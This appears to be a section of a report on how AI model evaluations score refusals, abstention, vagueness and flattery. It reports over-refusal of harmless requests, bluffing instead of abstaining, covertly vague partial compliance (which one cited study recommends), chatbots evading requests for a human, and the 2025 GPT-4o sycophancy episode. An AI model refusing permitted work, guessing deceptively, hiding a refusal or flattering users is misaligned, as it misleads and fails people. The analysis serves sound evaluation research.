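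The older over-refusal tests may now be too easy for leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts, 5,914 of them benign, from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated". If almost every model answers almost every prompt, the tests can no longer show which model is more evasive.

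Over-refusal can persist after developers train against a well-known list of trick phrases, because their models may still refuse harmless requests in situations the list leaves out. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced two further tests in *Beyond Over-Refusal*. One uses single prompts and marks the words that trigger refusals, and the other places requests in longer conversations where the context shows they are harmless. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, which studied small models that a court or law firm might run on its own computers, found that prompts invoking legal authority made refusals more common, so a lawyer who explained why they needed to discuss a crime could get less help than one who simply asked.

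### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different way to train for safety in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, and said it had used it for GPT-5. Its earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer fully or refuse. The new training scores the answer instead of the request, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. The model can therefore explain a subject in general terms while leaving out the dangerous details.

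OpenAI reported that the change made its models more helpful and safer, especially on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. OpenAI ran these comparisons on its own models and measured success against a safety policy it wrote. Still, the design removes one reason for over-refusal, because a flat refusal no longer gets the highest score when a safe and useful answer exists.

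A model can also lower its refusal rate by replacing refusals with generalities, which makes the rate less informative. An evaluator needs a scale like the four levels in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* to measure how much of the request each answer fulfils, and a separate judgement of whether the assistant had good reason to withhold the rest.

### How users and model judges rate refusals

Unlike harmlessness ratings, users' ratings tend to be lower for refusals. In PRISM, answers with refusal language tended to score lower, and Chatbot Arena votes show a much larger penalty. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes on answers to a single prompt. A classifier that agreed with his labels 88% of the time sorted the answers into five kinds. Ethical refusals cite harm, law or morality, while technical refusals cite something the model can't do, such as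 look up today's gold price. Disclaimers express the same kinds of concern but then attempt an answer.

Normal answers won 36% of their contests, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of their contests against normal answers.

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch then used two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to judge the same pairs of answers. Ethical refusals won 31% of contests with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama. But the models' judgments included far fewer ties than users' judgments did, which raises the win rate of every kind of answer. The next table therefore leaves out ties and shows the share of decided contests that each kind of answer won.

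| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Users and judges differ substantially only on ethical refusals. Pasch suggests that the judges favour these because they were trained to treat refusal as responsible behaviour. If so, a developer who uses such a judge to select models will tolerate more moralising refusals than users would. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

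Neither group is necessarily right. The voter is usually the person whose request the assistant has just declined, and may want something that would harm somebody else. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation software, which flagged 30% of them as potentially harmful. Refusals of these prompts did better but still won only about one in five decided contests, so votes heavily penalise justified refusals too. But the unflagged 70% included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, where users had reason to be annoyed.

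Votes also penalise honest abstention. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, 599 people rated answers to general questions over 18 interactions. Some answers were correct, some were deliberately false and, in most groups, some were "I'm unable to answer that question". Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

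People found refusals more acceptable when the assistant explained them, for example by saying it had found conflicting information, but only when refusals were rare. Refusing some questions also didn't lead people to rate the assistant's other answers as more accurate than those of an assistant that never refused. The participants had no personal need for the answers, and a wrong one had no consequences for them. Someone deciding whether to eat the rice might appreciate an honest "I don't know" more, at least after learning that the assistant would otherwise have given a wrong answer.

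### Does vagueness escape the penalty?

If users dislike open refusals, an assistant could try to please them by being vague. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!* by asking 480 people to rate 3,840 replies to potentially sensitive requests. They first assigned each participant a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. The replies ranged from a direct refusal to a full answer. One kind, which they call partial compliance, appeared cooperative but was deliberately vague or incomplete, without saying that it was a refusal.

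All four ways of holding back scored worse than a full answer. But a vague answer lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the assistant again less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Open refusals that gave an explanation or offered related information fell in between.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to protect people without frustrating them. That may be good advice when the details would be dangerous. But participants also disliked vague answers less than other ways of withholding help when they imagined having a harmless motive, and in those cases a vague answer is just evasive. A developer who relied on satisfaction scores would prefer an assistant that quietly left out what the user needed over one that openly refused, even though a user who is openly refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

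Pasch found that ethical disclaimers beat a normal answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Because a disclaimer can come before a complete answer, this result mainly suggests that users tolerate caution as long as they get help, rather than supporting the same conclusion.

Vague answers do worse when people can compare them with specific ones. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, the human judges preferred specific answers to vague ones, though the reward models often disagreed. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study saw one reply at a time, as most users do, so they had no better answer to compare it with. Side-by-side votes are therefore probably better than thumbs or satisfaction surveys at detecting vague answers, provided that at least one of the two assistants gives a specific answer.

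The reward models in the two studies seem to score vague answers differently. Zheng and colleagues found that theirs often ranked partial compliance below open refusals, although people preferred partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues used sensitive requests, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues studied vague answers to ordinary questions about research. A reward model may have learned to favour clear refusals of suspicious requests and impressive generalities elsewhere, so a developer would need to test it on both kinds of request.

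People sometimes prefer a reply that holds back. For *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Dey, Das and colleagues showed annotators 500 conversations in which an assistant had some evidence of what the user liked. Annotators chose the reply that acted on the user's preference 90.4% of the time when that preference was settled, but only 8.5% of the time when it was unclear. In the unclear cases, they more often chose a reply that asked about the preference (27.0%), checked that it still held (28.4%), or offered options without committing to one (26.6%).

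Eight language models acted directly on the uncertain preference in 59% of their replies. A metric that treats every clarifying question as a failure to comply would encourage this. The conversations concerned tastes, such as sweet or savoury food, so this percentage may not apply to questions of fact. But in the rice example too, a question about the cooker is worth asking only if the answer would change the advice.

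### When giving up counts as success

Companies also judge assistants by what users do next, and the same evasion can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. A common measure is engagement, which counts a further message as a good sign. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to estimate how refusals affect engagement, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer in public conversation logs from 2023 onwards.

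In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Comparing refused users with the rest without adjustment would have exaggerated the loss for some models, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For Koala-13B, an older model, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after.

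A further message can come from a frustrated user, though, and an engagement metric would still count it as interest. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals appeared to increase engagement by 8.2 points, but the uncertainty range included no effect. Of all messages after a refusal in this group, 41% were empty, which made the model try again. Of the non-empty ones, 78% repeated the refused request or pushed it further.

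Customer-service departments often want a high containment rate, which is the share of conversations that an automated system handles without passing the customer to a person. The rate measures how much work the system keeps away from staff, but it counts customers who gave up as well as those who solved their problem.

Suppose two assistants each receive 1,000 customers. The second is more evasive when people ask for a human.

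| Outcome | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
| Customer gives up | 200 | 300 |
| Customer reaches a person | 300 | 200 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |

The second assistant solves no more problems than the first but has a higher containment rate, because 100 more customers give up. If the staff solve every problem that reaches them, 800 customers have their problems solved with the first assistant and 700 with the second.

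Customers may give up on a chatbot after only a few failures. Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues of users who permanently abandoned a banking chatbot. About 45% left after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. Any who left without reaching a member of staff would have improved the bank's containment rate.

A resolution rate is meant to count solved problems, so it depends on how the company decides that a problem is solved. If the company assumes success whenever a customer leaves without asking for more help, the resolution rates in the example are also 70% and 80%. If it counts only customers who confirm that the problem is solved, customers who give up no longer raise the rate. But many satisfied customers leave without confirming anything, so this stricter rate will usually be too low, and the company can't tell by how much from the conversations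 alone.

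## How should a metric score a guess and an “I don't know”?

When an assistant doesn't know the answer, it can guess or say so. Most tests of knowledge and reasoning give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps to explain why assistants still bluff. Let q be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right. A guess earns q points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever q is above zero. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the birthday is in autumn. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being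 right, so under this scoring even a random guess is better than abstaining.

Their proof covers any question with a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which is right. Whatever the assistant believes, it must assign at least one answer a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The effect appears in results from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI's web page about the same research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models.

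| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

Accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. It is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors, so a partly invented answer could score higher than "I don't know".

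The ten benchmarks are prominent, not a random sample. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, also has tests in which "I don't know" can be the right answer. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same scoring in four other well-known tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. It adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where an assistant that knows nothing can pick at random among four options and earn a quarter of a point on average. On an open question, a guess helps only if the assistant has some idea of the answer.

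The proof shows which behaviour scores highest, but not how much of the bluffing in real assistants comes from scoring. Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors have another origin. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model should be expected to invent at least 20% of birthdays before any further training. Scoring matters later, when developers train the model further and choose between versions that guess and versions that abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which can favour confident detail over accuracy, much as some model judges mark down expressions of doubt.

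### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to make mistakes cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. Answering then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × L

which is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold t, the evaluator sets

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and a threshold of 90% needs 9. Some exams for people also penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

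Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly, so guessing on those adds, on average, 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The table compares four ways the model could behave.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
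| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Also abstains on 30 questions it knows | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always guesses scores higher on accuracy, while the model that abstains only when it is unsure scores higher under either penalty. The two models would tie at a penalty of one third, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly on questions the model doesn't know.

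Unnecessary abstention loses points too, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. But with a penalty of 3, even the model that always abstains scores higher than the guesser. That is reasonable if wrong answers do three times as much harm as right answers do good. If they don't, the penalty will lead a developer to choose an assistant that is safe but useless over one that is often helpful.

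A penalty for wrong answers can separate models that accuracy alone would rank equally. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how accurately models describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts in 38.8% of cases. But the Llama model invented its description in 30.0% of cases and the Gemma model in 58.7%, because the Llama model abstained far more often. With a penalty of 1 for each invented description, they score about 9 and −20. Three other models, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half the questions or more. As with TruthfulQA, the results can't show whether that was honesty or evasion.

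### Useful abstentions and long answers

Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained doesn't measure how useful they are. "I don't know" earns 0 even if the assistant goes on to explain where to find the answer, a practice *KGHaluBench* recommends and calls constructive abstention. Partial answers are also hard to classify. "Kalai's birthday is in autumn" is true and tells the user something, but a grader who wants a date can't count it as right. TruthfulQA at least scores informativeness on a separate scale.

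The questions also count equally, so an obscure date affects the score as much as the dose of a medicine. An assistant could improve its score by learning facts that nobody asks about.

Long answers are also hard to score as simply right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they say it would be natural to consider the number of errors. Suppose an assistant writes a biography with 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. On average 19 will be true, but the chance that all 20 are true is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Under that rule, with a threshold of 50%, the assistant should refuse to write the biography. A better reply would leave out the doubtful claims or mark them as uncertain, but a grader must check each claim to reward that.

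### Calibration and the Brier score

An assistant can also state its confidence as a number. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The user can then decide whether 80% is enough.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good such numbers are. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

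Brier score = (c − y)²

Lower is better. Suppose the assistant has a 25% chance of being right. If it says 25%, its expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Saying 90% gives 0.61, and saying 0% gives 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q, the expected score is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is smallest when c equals q, and the assistant can't change the second by stating a different number. The assistant therefore does best by stating its confidence honestly. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

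The square is essential because scoring the plain gap between c and y would reward exaggerated confidence. With the plain gap, an assistant with a 75% chance of being right would expect a loss of 0.375 for saying 75%, but only 0.25 for saying 100%.

Calibration alone isn't enough, as the earlier test of 100 questions shows. Suppose the model answers every question, gets 70 right and gives a confidence level for each one.

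| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on the 60 it knows, 25% on the rest | Yes | 0.075 |
| 70% on every question | Yes | 0.21 |
| 100% on every question | No | 0.30 |

The model that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score penalises this because it also depends on how well the stated numbers separate right answers from wrong ones.

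However, an assistant can get a good Brier score without knowing the answers. If it gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, it would get a perfect score of 0. Kalai and colleagues make the same criticism of calibration error, a related measure reported alongside accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. They add that an assistant that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%.

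Subtracting the Brier score from a point for correctness fixes this:

reward = y − (c − y)²

With honest confidence, the expected reward is q², so an assistant scores higher both by knowing more and by being honest about what it doesn't know. Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models on this kind of reward in 2025, in a method they called RLCR. He, He and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) that the RLCR reward is twice the average score over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, for an assistant that answers whenever c is at least t. At each threshold, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which is the earlier penalty scheme multiplied by 1 − t. Scoring stated confidence is therefore like testing at every threshold at once, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick one.

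### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says the aim is to answer as many questions correctly as possible while minimising wrong answers. It reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, perhaps because extra reasoning helped them recognise what they didn't know. SimpleQA's designers also proposed a score that penalises errors. But people often report accuracy alone, which doesn't distinguish mistakes from abstentions.

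AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, puts the penalty into its main score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints an example that asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The models have no access to search, and a model judge grades their answers. The score is

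100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so the penalty is 1 and the threshold 50%. Nearly right answers that lack the required detail earn 0, like abstentions. A separate hallucination rate gives the share of questions that the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get right.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, and only three scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, even though its accuracy was 36%. A model that always abstained would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, but even the most cautious model tested attempted 42% of the questions. The scores are low partly because the developers tried out questions on leading models and kept the set difficult.

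Models have improved quickly since then. The top score listed by Artificial Analysis rose from 33 in April 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 44 by September (GPT-6 Astra), so a model that always abstained would no longer be near the top.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since its score is 22 points below its accuracy, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is more than two thirds of the 32% it didn't get right, so the most accurate model still usually guesses when it doesn't know.

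Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than about half of the questions correctly. A developer who looked only at hallucination rates would choose it over Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a rate of 11% but answers more questions correctly.

### Does the right penalty depend on the stakes?

With a penalty of 1, a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that no single penalty suits every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing how many people a lift can carry.

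The choice of penalty can change which model scores best. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 5% wrongly. The table shows its score and Fable 5.1's recalculated with other penalties.

| Penalty | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
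| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

These are estimates from rounded figures, and the models might have abstained more if the instructions had mentioned a higher penalty. Still, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if users care only about right answers, as in a pub quiz, and Carbon is better at any threshold above about 35%.

Even a penalty chosen for one question may be too crude, because different wrong answers to that question can do different amounts of harm. If an assistant wrongly says that last night's rice is safe, someone may fall ill, but if it wrongly says the rice is dangerous, someone only throws away some rice.

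Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the prompt, an approach they call an open rubric. For example, an abstention could earn 75% of the credit for a right answer and a mistake none, which has the same effect as a penalty of 3. The evaluator no longer has to decide on the right penalty, because a good model should adjust to whatever scoring it is given, guessing freely if there is no penalty. The researchers want established benchmarks to use open rubrics because developers give less attention to specialised tests of hallucination.

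The researchers tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked at accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, it improved all four models' scores at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, though at 0 the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

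The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level.

Open rubrics measure whether a model can follow a stated threshold, but users rarely state one. Someone who asks whether leftover rice is safe to eat expects the assistant to work out that food poisoning is worse than wasting the rice. An evaluator could test this by asking specialists to set penalties for each type of question and hiding those penalties from the model, though the specialists would probably disagree about some of them.

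### Training on error penalties

Developers can also train models on a score that rewards honest abstention. Earlier projects mostly used a fixed penalty. TruthRL used a penalty of 1. Reinforced Hesitation trained a separate model for each penalty, arguing that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and used the t/(1 − t) penalty, but their model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold.

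He and colleagues trace that last failure to a detail of the training method, GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO measures how far each reward is from the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. A penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1 and 0, each 0.5 from the average, while a penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0, each 4.5 from it. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the model gets the same signal whatever the penalty. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

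He and colleagues leave the division out of their own method, RLEC. Very high thresholds then produce penalties large enough to destabilise training, so RLEC gradually scales down all the rewards at high thresholds over training. Scaling a right answer's reward and a wrong answer's penalty by the same factor doesn't change when answering is better than saying “I don't know”. When they put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold, which supports their explanation.

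They trained two fairly small Qwen3 models on 30,000 maths and general-knowledge questions. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on accuracy alone, so it had lost little knowledge by learning to abstain. RLCR, which has the model state its confidence, did slightly better than RLEC on a combined score for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one.

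The average of 81% is below the 90% the prompt required, and the results were much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a later version of SimpleQA, the larger model got only 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. With thresholds in the prompt, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the threshold by an average of 36.8 percentage points, close to the shortfall of about 37.5 points it would have had if its accuracy had stayed at 8.3% at every threshold. Its overall score was higher than that of the model trained on plain accuracy, but below the zero it would have got by always abstaining. On these questions the model had learned to abstain more often, but had barely learned to tell which of its answers were right.

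## What happens when ratings become the training target?

A penalty for wrong answers works only if someone can tell which answers are wrong. Most requests have no answer key, so developers also train assistants on people's ratings. Any preference raters have for confidence or agreement then affects what the assistant writes, as well as how it scores.

### How a small bias grows

Random mistakes in ratings mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a bias doesn't, because it pushes the same way each time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant on people's ratings. It found that annotators' inconsistencies were biased in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts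 and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

If raters compare a flattering answer with a frank one and choose the flattering one 55% of the time, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula will score it higher by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. This difference accurately reflects the raters' preference, and so far the effect is small.

Training then acts on that gap. A common method maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original assistant. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If b is the strength of the penalty, the best result this training can reach is

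new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / b)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Training therefore multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.20/b). The table assumes that the original assistant flattered the user in 10% of its answers.

| Strength of penalty, b | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
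| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | About 23,000 | Over 99.9% |

Only 55% of the raters preferred the flattering answer, but an assistant trained with a weak penalty flatters nearly everyone. This happens because training favours the higher-scoring answer every time, rather than matching the split among raters.

Answer quality usually rises early in training, when an assistant can score higher by staying on topic and finishing its sentences, which are real improvements. Once most answers do that, more of the remaining gains in score come from features that the reward model overvalues, such as flattery. Training also produces answers unlike any that people rated, such as one with twenty citations, so extremal Goodhart applies too.

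### When quality turns down

Tracking quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used the scores of a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised an assistant to score well on a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

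They described the gold score, R, with a separate formula for each of the two ways of using the proxy. Both formulas depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised assistant and the original.

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Broadly, α describes the initial gain and β how strongly quality then declines. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

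For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so an example is easy to calculate. The next table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold score, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

With these constants, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and choosing from 1,000 is slightly worse than choosing from 100. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. This test makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after all the results were in.

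Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores and a weaker decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

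Because the gold model's scores count as correct by definition, the curves don't reflect the errors that real raters make. If people prefer confident answers, their ratings could keep rising after accuracy has started to fall, and a developer who tracked only ratings would not see that accuracy had peaked.

### More data and other training methods

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 era, and later researchers have tested how far the pattern extends. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites work by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues that found a similar rise and fall even in methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. In other studies it cites, combining several reward models or scoring answers more cautiously reduced the decline.

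Aouad and colleagues' own contribution is a limit on how much a given amount of preference data can achieve. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of those, and the best of many normally distributed draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

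For example, if p is 1%, then 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ, and 10 million allow up to 4.9σ. A hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 27%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM), because allowing more divergence than the data can support risks over-optimisation.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the gold model again stood in for people, and its choices were either correct or randomly noisy. More data averages out random noise, but if raters shared a taste for flattery, more data would only help the reward model learn that taste more precisely.

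### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, who then numbered about 500 million a week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

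OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift. It also says memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

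A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can make training encourage behaviour it used to discourage. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, a flattering answer loses 0.4 points overall. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, it gains 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage flattery. These figures are invented because OpenAI didn't give its weights.

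Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then over-optimised against it, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's account doesn't confirm this. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with thumbs ratings. A hired rater reading about somebody else's quarrel has less reason to prefer an answer that takes that person's side.

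Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, looked fine, as did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

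OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's negative impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, citing positive reactions from users who had tried the model, and later said this was the wrong call.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An update trained partly on thumbs ratings should get better ratings whether or not its advice has improved. The expert testers provided more independent evidence because the update had not been trained to please them.

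By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The fuller account of 2 May made further promises:

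- to add sycophancy tests to the release process
- to let problems such as hallucination, deception or personality block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before its release
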